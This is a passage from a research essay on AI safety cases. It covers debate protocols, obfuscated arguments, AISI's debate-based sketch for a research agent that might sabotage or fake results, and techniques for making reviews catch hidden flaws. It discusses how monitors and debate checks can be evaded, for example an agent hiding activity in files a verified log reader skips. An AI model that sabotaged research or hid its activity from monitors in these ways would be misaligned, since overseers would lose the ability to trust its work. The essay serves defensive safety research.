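Pfau, of AISI, asked whether Barnes was unmoved by the result because the problem had always been one of completeness. In that case, the result should still be news to most people who knew about obfuscated arguments. Pfau also wondered whether Barnes objected that proving a small Bob exists is too weak to matter in practice. Barnes confirmed the first explanation.

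Both of them wanted to know how often honest debaters can find stable arguments. Barnes mentioned Christiano's example of unsupervised translation as a case where they probably can't. A model that has learned a language only from untranslated text may interpret a sentence correctly but have no compact argument for its interpretation. But the honest debaters in the physics experiments may have used poor tactics, and could perhaps have built more stable arguments from independent lines of evidence. Barnes also thought the general method for obfuscating any false claim might fail in practice.

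Barnes said the 2025 definition of stability excluded any argument in which errors accumulate, including a proof that needs every step to be right. The July 2026 definition allows such arguments but gives them a high ρ, so debate saves little compared with checking everything.

Irving agreed with Barnes's assessment and said that most experiments since 2020 had been too weak to detect the problem. Pfau suggested testing debaters on questions such as whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another. Only the debaters, not the judge, would see the proof. A dishonest debater could offer a correct proof that isn't the one in the book, so the honest debater would have to argue from a sense of which proof is more natural. Pfau wasn't sure what would count as independent evidence in this setting.

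### An attempt to train the debaters

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, report what they call the first complete test of the protocol with trained language models. They used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages often several thousand words long. Each debate was about whether a proposed answer was correct. Alice and Bob both began as a one-billion-parameter Llama model. Larger commercial models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, replaced the human judge.

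Bob learned from the judge's verdicts in every round of training. His penalty was the squared difference between his probability and the correct answer. Alice learned from her debate rewards only in every fifth round, so that Bob had time to respond to her current strategy.

Neither Alice nor Bob improved much. Bob's accuracy stayed around 60%, and his errors rose and fell without a clear trend. Alice's rewards were mostly negative, and training barely changed her model. The results were similar with models of three and eight billion parameters. The larger one took four days to complete 120 rounds.

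A sample debate suggests why. Alice's sub-claims drifted away from the claim they were meant to support, so whether they were true had little bearing on it. Bob gave probabilities close to 50% at every level, even though he could see the passage.

Guan and Hou conclude that the agents fell into degenerate strategies, either exploiting weaknesses in the estimator or settling into play that conveyed no information. They attribute this to a mismatch between the protocol's incentives and what gradient-based training can learn, and say that scale alone doesn't explain the failure. Their measurements fit uninformative play much better than exploitation, because Alice hardly changed during training and so can't have learned to exploit the estimator.

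The models' small size may also explain the failure, since the debaters couldn't write relevant sub-claims or judge them with any confidence. Guan and Hou list it among the likely causes. Their debates were shallow and included no arguments built to hide a flaw. The experiment therefore shows that the theorem doesn't guarantee successful training, as its proof already suggested. It doesn't show how current models would do, or whether a trained Bob would resist obfuscation.

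Guan and Hou suggest first making the judge's verdicts reliable, then training Bob on clean sub-claims with known answers, and then letting the two debaters compete. They would leave hidden flaws until last.

### A safety case that relies on debate

AISI's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) sets out what a developer would have to show to rely on such a protocol. It concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The agent works in an offline data centre for about 12 hours, doing what would take a person one or two weeks, and sends back something like a research paper. The company then resets the data centre. The sketch mainly addresses the danger that the agent sabotages the research, for instance by faking results.

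The developer trains the agent through debate and continues training it while it is in use. The argument that this is safe has four key claims:

- Training has brought the agent close to its best possible strategy in the debate game.
- An agent that plays this way gives wrong answers in only a small share of cases.
- The share of wrong answers stays small while the agent is in use.
- The agent can't cause an unacceptable outcome with so few wrong answers.

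One assumption behind the second claim is that there are no obfuscated arguments. The sketch describes a hypothetical process that follows every branch of a debate and asks a judge about every leaf. Carrying this out would take far too much work, so the developer has to prove that the real debate, which follows only one branch, gives nearly the same answers. The proof fails if a dishonest debater can win with an obfuscated argument, because the full process would reach the false leaf and the real debate probably wouldn't.

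The sketch AISI published in May 2025 expressed optimism that a forthcoming paper on prover-estimator debate would supply the proof. A developer who cited the paper's theorem when it appeared the next month would have been relying on a mistaken result.

The second claim also needs the expensive process to be stable. The sketch leaves the evidence box for stability blank because its authors weren't yet sure how to support it. They can calculate what follows if the process is stable, but they don't know how often it is stable for questions about AI research.

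Human judgement is another weak point. A commenter on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post imagined judges who always rate claims with a negative tone as improbable. Alice could then word her sub-claims so that Bob had to contradict either the judge or himself. Irving replied that a consistent bias like this can spoil even the full process, even without obfuscation. He was especially worried about judgements of AI safety research, because people like to be optimistic about new safety schemes.

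As an added safeguard in the sketch, a version of the model trained as a checker debates the finished research paper several times, and the company uses the paper only if it passes every time. If each debate independently had a 20% chance of missing a false result, five debates would all miss it only about 0.03% of the time. But if the debates miss it because the model can't find the flaw, the chance that they all miss it stays close to 20% however many the company runs.

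*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* concludes that the argument is "not strong with current techniques". Its gaps are easy to see because the authors list the objections they can't answer and leave boxes empty. A reviewer could reject the case today without finding a hidden flaw, but reviewing it would be harder once a developer had filled every box.

The sketch hardly discusses who would do that task. It mentions outside verification only as a way to confirm that the company follows its deployment rules. A full review would need mathematicians to check the theorem and machine-learning researchers to judge whether training had come close enough to the best strategy. It would also need people who understand how human judges go wrong, and security engineers to examine the data centre. Outsiders would need access to the training records, because a published theorem cannot show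 how a particular training run went.

AISI has much of this expertise, but it would be assessing an argument it designed itself. The company could instead give the case to an AI critic. But if the critic had been trained through the same kind of debate, its assessment would be trustworthy only if the second key claim were true.

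## Building a case so that one hidden flaw matters less

A trained critic is one defence against a flaw that nobody can find. The author can also arrange the case so that one false claim does less damage, or so that there are fewer places where one could go unnoticed.

### Spare sub-claims

The simplest change is to give a claim more support than it needs. Suppose the company backs G2, the claim that the monitor reliably flags attempts at damage, with five sub-claims. These sub-claims draw on the trial of staged attempts, a second trial by an outside firm, a search of old logs, an inspection of the monitor's rules, and a month in which engineers double-checked its decisions. If any three sub-claims are enough to support G2, the argument still holds when two are false, whereas one false sub-claim would defeat it if all five were required.

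The stability measure ρ, which shows how far small errors in sub-claims can distort the claim above them, puts a number on this difference. Brown-Cohen and colleagues don't give a formula for claims of this kind, but one follows from their definition. Suppose a claim needs at least k of its q sub-claims, and all q are true. The claim fails only if at least q − k + 1 of them are false. Bob, as a dishonest estimator, can say that exactly that many have failed and that every group of that size is equally likely to be the false one. He is then completely wrong about the claim, but his error on each sub-claim is only (q − k + 1)/q. Dividing 1 by that error gives

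ρ = q/(q − k + 1).

No other lie gives Bob a better ratio. If each sub-claim is false with probability at most ε, the expected number of false ones is at most qε. The probability that q − k + 1 or more are false is therefore at most qε/(q − k + 1).

The table applies the formula to four kinds of claim. The last column gives 1/ρ<sup>4</sup>, the average reward that prover-estimator debate guarantees an honest author after three rounds of splitting.

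| What each claim needs | False sub-claims that defeat it | ρ | Guaranteed reward at depth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 5 of 5 | 1 | 5 | 1/625, or 0.0016 |
| All 3 of 3 | 1 | 3 | 1/81, or 0.012 |
| Any 3 of 5 | 3 | 5/3 | 0.13 |
| Any 2 of 3 | 2 | 3/2 | 0.20 |

Requiring three of five subclaims instead of all five makes the guaranteed reward 81 times as large, so an honest author is much easier to tell apart from one who is guessing. Spot checks also work better. After three rounds of splitting each claim into five, a case has 125 leaf claims under either rule. One false leaf defeats the top claim if every step needs all five subclaims, but at least 27 must be false if every step needs only three.

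The spare sub-claims cost money, because somebody has to run the second trial and search the old logs. They also increase the computation Bob needs. In the published proof, it grows with 2<sup>3q</sup>, where q is the number of sub-claims, so adding two spares to a claim that needs three raises that factor from 512 to 32,768.

The formula also assumes that every sub-claim starts out true. If two of the five lines of evidence for G2 are already wrong, G2 is still true, but it now depends on all of the remaining three, so ρ has risen to 3. This loss of redundancy may go unnoticed.

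A larger problem is that errors can be linked. Suppose each of the five sub-claims has a 10% chance of being false. If the errors are independent, at least three are false only about 0.9% of the time. If they are linked in the worst way, this happens 16.7% of the time, which is worse than the 10% risk of relying on one sub-claim. ρ is defined for the worst case, so requiring a majority of a larger set of sub-claims doesn't lower it. A claim that needs 51 of 101 sub-claims has a ρ of 1.98. Spare evidence is better than one good piece only if someone can show that the pieces don't share a weakness. All five lines of evidence for G2 might depend on the same incomplete logs. An AI author can produce a sixth and seventh line in minutes, but they may well share that weakness too.

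### Why the hazard list can't have spares

Redundancy works when several sub-claims support the same claim, but a safety case has to address each of its top-level hazards separately. In the GSN argument that Feakins and colleagues drew for an advanced AI system, the top claim is that the system does not lead to catastrophic impact. Beneath it are two hazardous events: the model helping someone build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' aims. Each has its own controls during development, at deployment and afterwards. Several controls may back each other up against one hazard, but however well the company stops the model from answering questions about nerve agents, it still has to control deception.

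The top step therefore needs every hazard on the list, and its ρ is the number of hazards. The published debate protocol uses a single ρ for the whole tree, so the most fragile step determines its value. With five hazards at the top, the guaranteed reward at depth 3 stays at 1/625 even if every claim below needs only three of its five subclaims. A protocol with separate weights for each level could probably reward the redundancy lower down, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues don't present one.

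A hazard that nobody listed is even worse, because the case has no sub-claim about it for a spare to back up. The company can reduce this risk by having two teams list hazards separately and keeping every hazard on either list. Voting on which hazards to keep would be a mistake, because it would drop any that only one team had thought of. Feakins and colleagues add that it is currently unclear which hazardous events a case for a frontier AI system should cover.

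### Sub-claims that a machine can check

Mathematical proofs can't have spare steps in this way, because one wrong step normally ruins them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could supply machine-checked proofs for mathematical sub-claims and keep debate for other sub-claims, those that need human judgement.

For a machine-checked proof, the author writes every step in a formal language such as Lean or Rocq, and a small program tests each step against fixed rules, so no critic has to guess which step is false. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, points out that it doesn't matter if a language model writes nonsense, because the checker rejects the proof and the model has to try again.

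Length stops being a problem for the same reason. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), Claude wrote a complete computer-checked proof of the theorem in 11 days, using 13 million lines of Lean and 29,500 intermediate theorems. Nobody could review that by hand, but the theorem can be stated in one line: no positive whole numbers satisfy a<sup>n</sup> + b<sup>n</sup> = c<sup>n</sup> when n is greater than 2. A reader who understands that line, and trusts the checker and the definitions, can accept the result without reading the proof.

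Similar proofs now exist for ordinary software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, working on the compiled code that a computer runs. The project, a collaboration with the company Theorem, also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for bugs by running programs on huge numbers of inputs to see which cause a crash. For each library, a short program called a harness passes the inputs to the code under test. Claude's proofs cover every input up to a size limit, while fuzzing covers only the inputs it has tried. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover 239 entry points and inputs under 64 megabytes, on a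 mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux.

*Pre-QED* (2026), a paper about the project, explains what people still have to trust. The harness must test the right thing, since the researchers wrote no other specification. The model of the processor and operating system must match real ones, and the proof checker and the computer it runs on must be sound. The proofs typically run to about 600,000 lines of Rocq and need essentially no human review. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, notes that working on compiled code also removes the need to trust the compiler, but considers the remaining list of trusted parts huge.

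### Whether the theorem matches the claim

Suppose the company has a proof that the monitor's log reader never crashes on any file under 64 megabytes. The proof could still hold if the log reader silently skipped one type of file, because skipping a file isn't a crash. G2 could then be false, because the agent could hide its activity in those files.

This gap is easy to overlook even in a clear theorem. In *log who watches the watchers*, kirancodes quotes a theorem that, for a file-compression library written in Lean, compressing any data under a gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original. A program that left every file unchanged would also satisfy this theorem, without compressing anything. The theorem also doesn't cover corrupted files that the compressor never produced.

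Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) describes logic bugs, a class of errors that software can have even if it never crashes. A logic bug makes software break an implicit rule it should follow, such as who may delete a file, and it rarely causes a failure that automated tools can detect. These are the errors that would matter most for an agent with access to a company's systems.

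A proof can also cover a simplified model of the software. *finding bugs that frontier models miss*, an account by developers working on the Monad blockchain, describes a proof that users could always pay their fees. At first it covered only a model of the balance checks, but the developers later proved that the C++ function behaved the same way as the model. Attempting the proof had already exposed a design bug within weeks, before any code existed.

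A failed proof attempt is harder to interpret. *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* warns that a formal model written by an AI may be correct but so clumsy that proving anything about it is very difficult. If a company can't prove that its monitor is safe, the monitor may be unsafe, or it may be safe but awkwardly described.

In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that because AI has made proofs easier to produce, the bottleneck is now choosing what to prove. Keles adds that when verification took experts years, their reputations depended on proving something worthwhile, and other specialists examined the results. Keles guesses that AI has multiplied the amount of "formally verified" software by a thousand, so that kind of scrutiny can't keep up. Keles wants people to say which properties of software they have proved instead of calling it verified.

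In a GSN case, a machine-checked proof should support a leaf claim that repeats the theorem in plain words, including the limits on its inputs. A side-claim should state that the theorem is enough to establish the claim above the leaf. This replaces hundreds of thousands of steps that nobody could review with a few sentences that a critic can attack. Those sentences can still contain a hidden flaw, but there are few enough for reviewers to spend days on each one.

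Formal methods will never cover most of the coding agent's case. Feakins and colleagues expect these methods to struggle with general-purpose neural networks, since people have long doubted how practical they are even for more modest software. AI has weakened those doubts about modest software, but it hasn't produced a formal statement of G4, the claim that the staged attempts were at least as hard to spot as real ones.

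### Building from approved theories

Reviewers could also reuse their work on reasoning that people can't fully formalise. Bloomfield described a research tool that assembles a case automatically, linked to the Assurance 2.0 method he developed with Rushby. The user supplies the top claim, a description of the system, the available evidence and a set of theories. Each theory is a reusable rule for splitting claims about specified kinds of things. One simple theory splits the claim that a system meets its requirements into a claim about what the system does and another about qualities such as speed.

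A theory for monitors might allow the author to conclude that a monitor is reliable against a given hazard if four things are true:

- The monitor flagged enough of the staged attempts.
- The staged attempts were at least as hard to spot as real ones.
- Nobody who tuned the monitor wrote any of the attempts.
- The monitor hasn't changed since the trial.

An author who used this invented theory would have to make a claim about who wrote the attempts, whereas in the original case a critic had to think of that objection without help.

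Reviewers then concentrate on whether the theories are valid and suit this system, and whether the tool is trustworthy. Bloomfield calls the rest "knitting". Suppose a tool builds all of a case's roughly 66 inferences from six theories. Reviewers with time to read 66 inferences once each could instead read each theory 11 times. If each reading has a 60% chance of catching a bad rule, 11 independent readings would all miss it about once in 24,000 times. Real readings wouldn't be independent, since specialists often miss the same mistakes, but the theories would also get further scrutiny every time another company used them.

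The tool also checks for evidence and system components that the argument never uses. It can generate every case that satisfies a given constraint and pick the cheapest, or the one people should find easiest to follow. An AI that wrote a long, fragile case would then have to explain why the simpler ones weren't good enough.

This approach doesn't help with leaf claims. Even if every theory in a case is valid, one of the case's 200 pieces of evidence could still be false. A bad theory also does more damage than a bad inference, because it undermines every case that relies on it.

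Bloomfield lists several other doubts. Theories are hard to understand, and particular systems need specific theories. The method depends on translating claims into logic, which can change their meaning. Nobody has studied how safety reviewers use cases in practice, so automation may remove work that they depend on. Bloomfield also notes that correcting the wording of a case can lead to "Eureka moments". People who struggle to write a case sometimes come to understand their system better, and a company may lose that understanding if a tool writes the case.

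AI developers would also need theories that deserve approval. Feakins and colleagues point to a rich literature on argument patterns for older safety-critical industries and a growing one for language models. Decades of accidents have shown where the patterns for engines and reactors fail, but there is very little such experience with theories that connect tests of an AI agent to its behaviour after release.

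### Limits on length

A regulator could refuse cases above a certain length. The right limit depends on how much reviewers can read and how reliably they recognise a false claim. In the 200-claim example, reviewers who recognise a false claim 60% of the time need three passes. If they have time for 300 readings, the case can have at most 100 leaf claims. If they recognise a false claim 30% of the time, they need seven passes, and the limit drops to 42.

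An author could get around this limit by packing more into each claim. "The monitor catches all 40 kinds of attack" counts as one leaf, but a reviewer has to check 40 things to confirm it, and will probably check them less carefully than if they were listed separately. Authors could also move the difficult reasoning into the documents that the leaves cite. The limit therefore has to apply to everything a reviewer must read to judge the case, including the evidence. Machine-checked proofs should be exempt, though their definitions and theorems should count.

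Feakins and colleagues point out that safety cases are sometimes long because they cover both the whole system and its components. A strict length limit would reject some of these cases even if they were sound. Authors might also meet the limit by leaving out awkward details, which could encourage what the field calls paper safety, where the document is only a formality for approving a decision. The most defensible way to shorten a case is to simplify the system. For example, a company that removes an agent's internet access no longer needs claims about what the agent might do online.

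### A duty to show that the flaw would have turned up

The number of claims is only a rough guide to whether reviewers can check them. For more direct evidence, a regulator could require the author to show that the review would probably have found a flaw if the case contained one. Barnes wanted a debate protocol to provide this test.

One way to meet this duty is to plant false claims in copies of the case and count how many the reviewers find. If they find all of 26 planted flaws, the regulator can be 95% confident that the reviewers catch at least 89% of flaws of that kind, the rate needed in the 200-claim example. Planting one flaw per copy would require 26 full reviews, which would be very expensive. Planting several in each copy would cost less, but it might make the reviewers more suspicious than they would be in a real review.

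The words "of that kind" are a serious limitation. As with Bob's planted problems in debate, the result is informative only if the planted flaws are as hard to find as the real ones. An author, human or AI, will tend to plant flaws that people already know how to look for, so someone else should choose them. They should include false claims that reviewers can't detect from the text alone, such as an accurate-looking report of a trial that tested the wrong version of the monitor. The duty would give the regulator a reason to reject a case whose reviewers miss even the easier flaws, but it would still not establish that a case is free of obfuscation.

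### Keeping the structure in human hands

People could also write the main argument themselves and let AI fill in the details. Irving and other researchers at AISI defend a version of this idea in *Automation collapse*, which concerns AI systems that do alignment research. They describe three ways of using AI to develop a method for training safe models:

- **Human-written method.** People design the method and use AI for details, such as labelling thousands of parts of a neural network. They are confident that these details can't make the method unsafe.
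- **AI-written method, checked by tests.** An AI agent designs the method, and people look only at how the resulting models perform in tests.
- **AI-written method, checked by reading.** People also study the AI's algorithms, experiments and reasoning.

Relying on tests means people don't have to follow any AI-written arguments, but Irving's team asks what would justify trusting the tests. If an AI agent spends months searching for a training method that passes, people need a reason to believe that an unsafe model would have failed. They could get one by studying what the agent did, but that means reading its reasoning. Otherwise, they need an argument that the agent, research environment and tests are safe as a whole. That combination is itself a human-designed method with details supplied by AI, so the tests-only plan turns into the human-written one and needs the same scrutiny.

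Irving's team concludes that people should write a safety case for the arrangement before starting it, and should show that the tests would catch an unsafe model. This is the same duty proposed above for authors. The case would have to deal with known problems, including obfuscated arguments.

The team also recommends looking for a less automated version of the plan. For example, the plan might depend on an AI agent that can invent any experiment that might trick a model into misbehaving. If people have good reason to think this agent would succeed, a simpler set-up where one model only rewrites the situations that a second model faces might work as well. This set-up is easier to analyse and secure, and it may also work with weaker models, which are less likely to be scheming.

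For the coding agent, engineers would write G0 to G4, the side-claims and the standard of evidence for each leaf. A model might then fill in a table with one row per hazard, giving the trial, the date and the result. Because each entry would have a fixed place and meaning, the model could not split a false claim into parts of its own choosing, a step that Barnes and Christiano's recipe requires.

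One commenter on *Automation collapse* restated its argument more generally: people can learn whether a process is safe from its design or from its results, and either way they need an argument that connects what they see to safety. That argument could be very simple, in which case the collapse would matter little. The commenter also pointed out that having people read the AI's reasoning doesn't avoid the problem, because someone still has to argue that human approval is a sign of safety even when the reasoning is unlike anything people have judged before.

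Another commenter asked how people would become confident that AI-supplied details can't make a human-written method unsafe. Nobody answered. The question matters for safety cases because, if engineers write four sound sub-claims and a model supplies 200 leaf claims beneath them, one false leaf can still defeat the case. A human-written structure protects the inferences people wrote, but not the leaves, unless they are easy to check or other claims can support the case when one fails.

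A third commenter asked what "less automation" meant. The reply was that it mostly means restricting what the AI agent can do, which won't always be possible, and that the idea is hard to test because nobody yet has a well-developed argument that people can recognise correct AI safety work.

People also write bad structures. Greenwell and colleagues collected all their fallacies from cases written long before language models, and an AI might have proposed a better way to divide up the hazards. A company could take suggestions from a model and still have engineers write out and defend every step they adopt. This would be slower than accepting the model's case, and competition between developers would make it tempting to skip.
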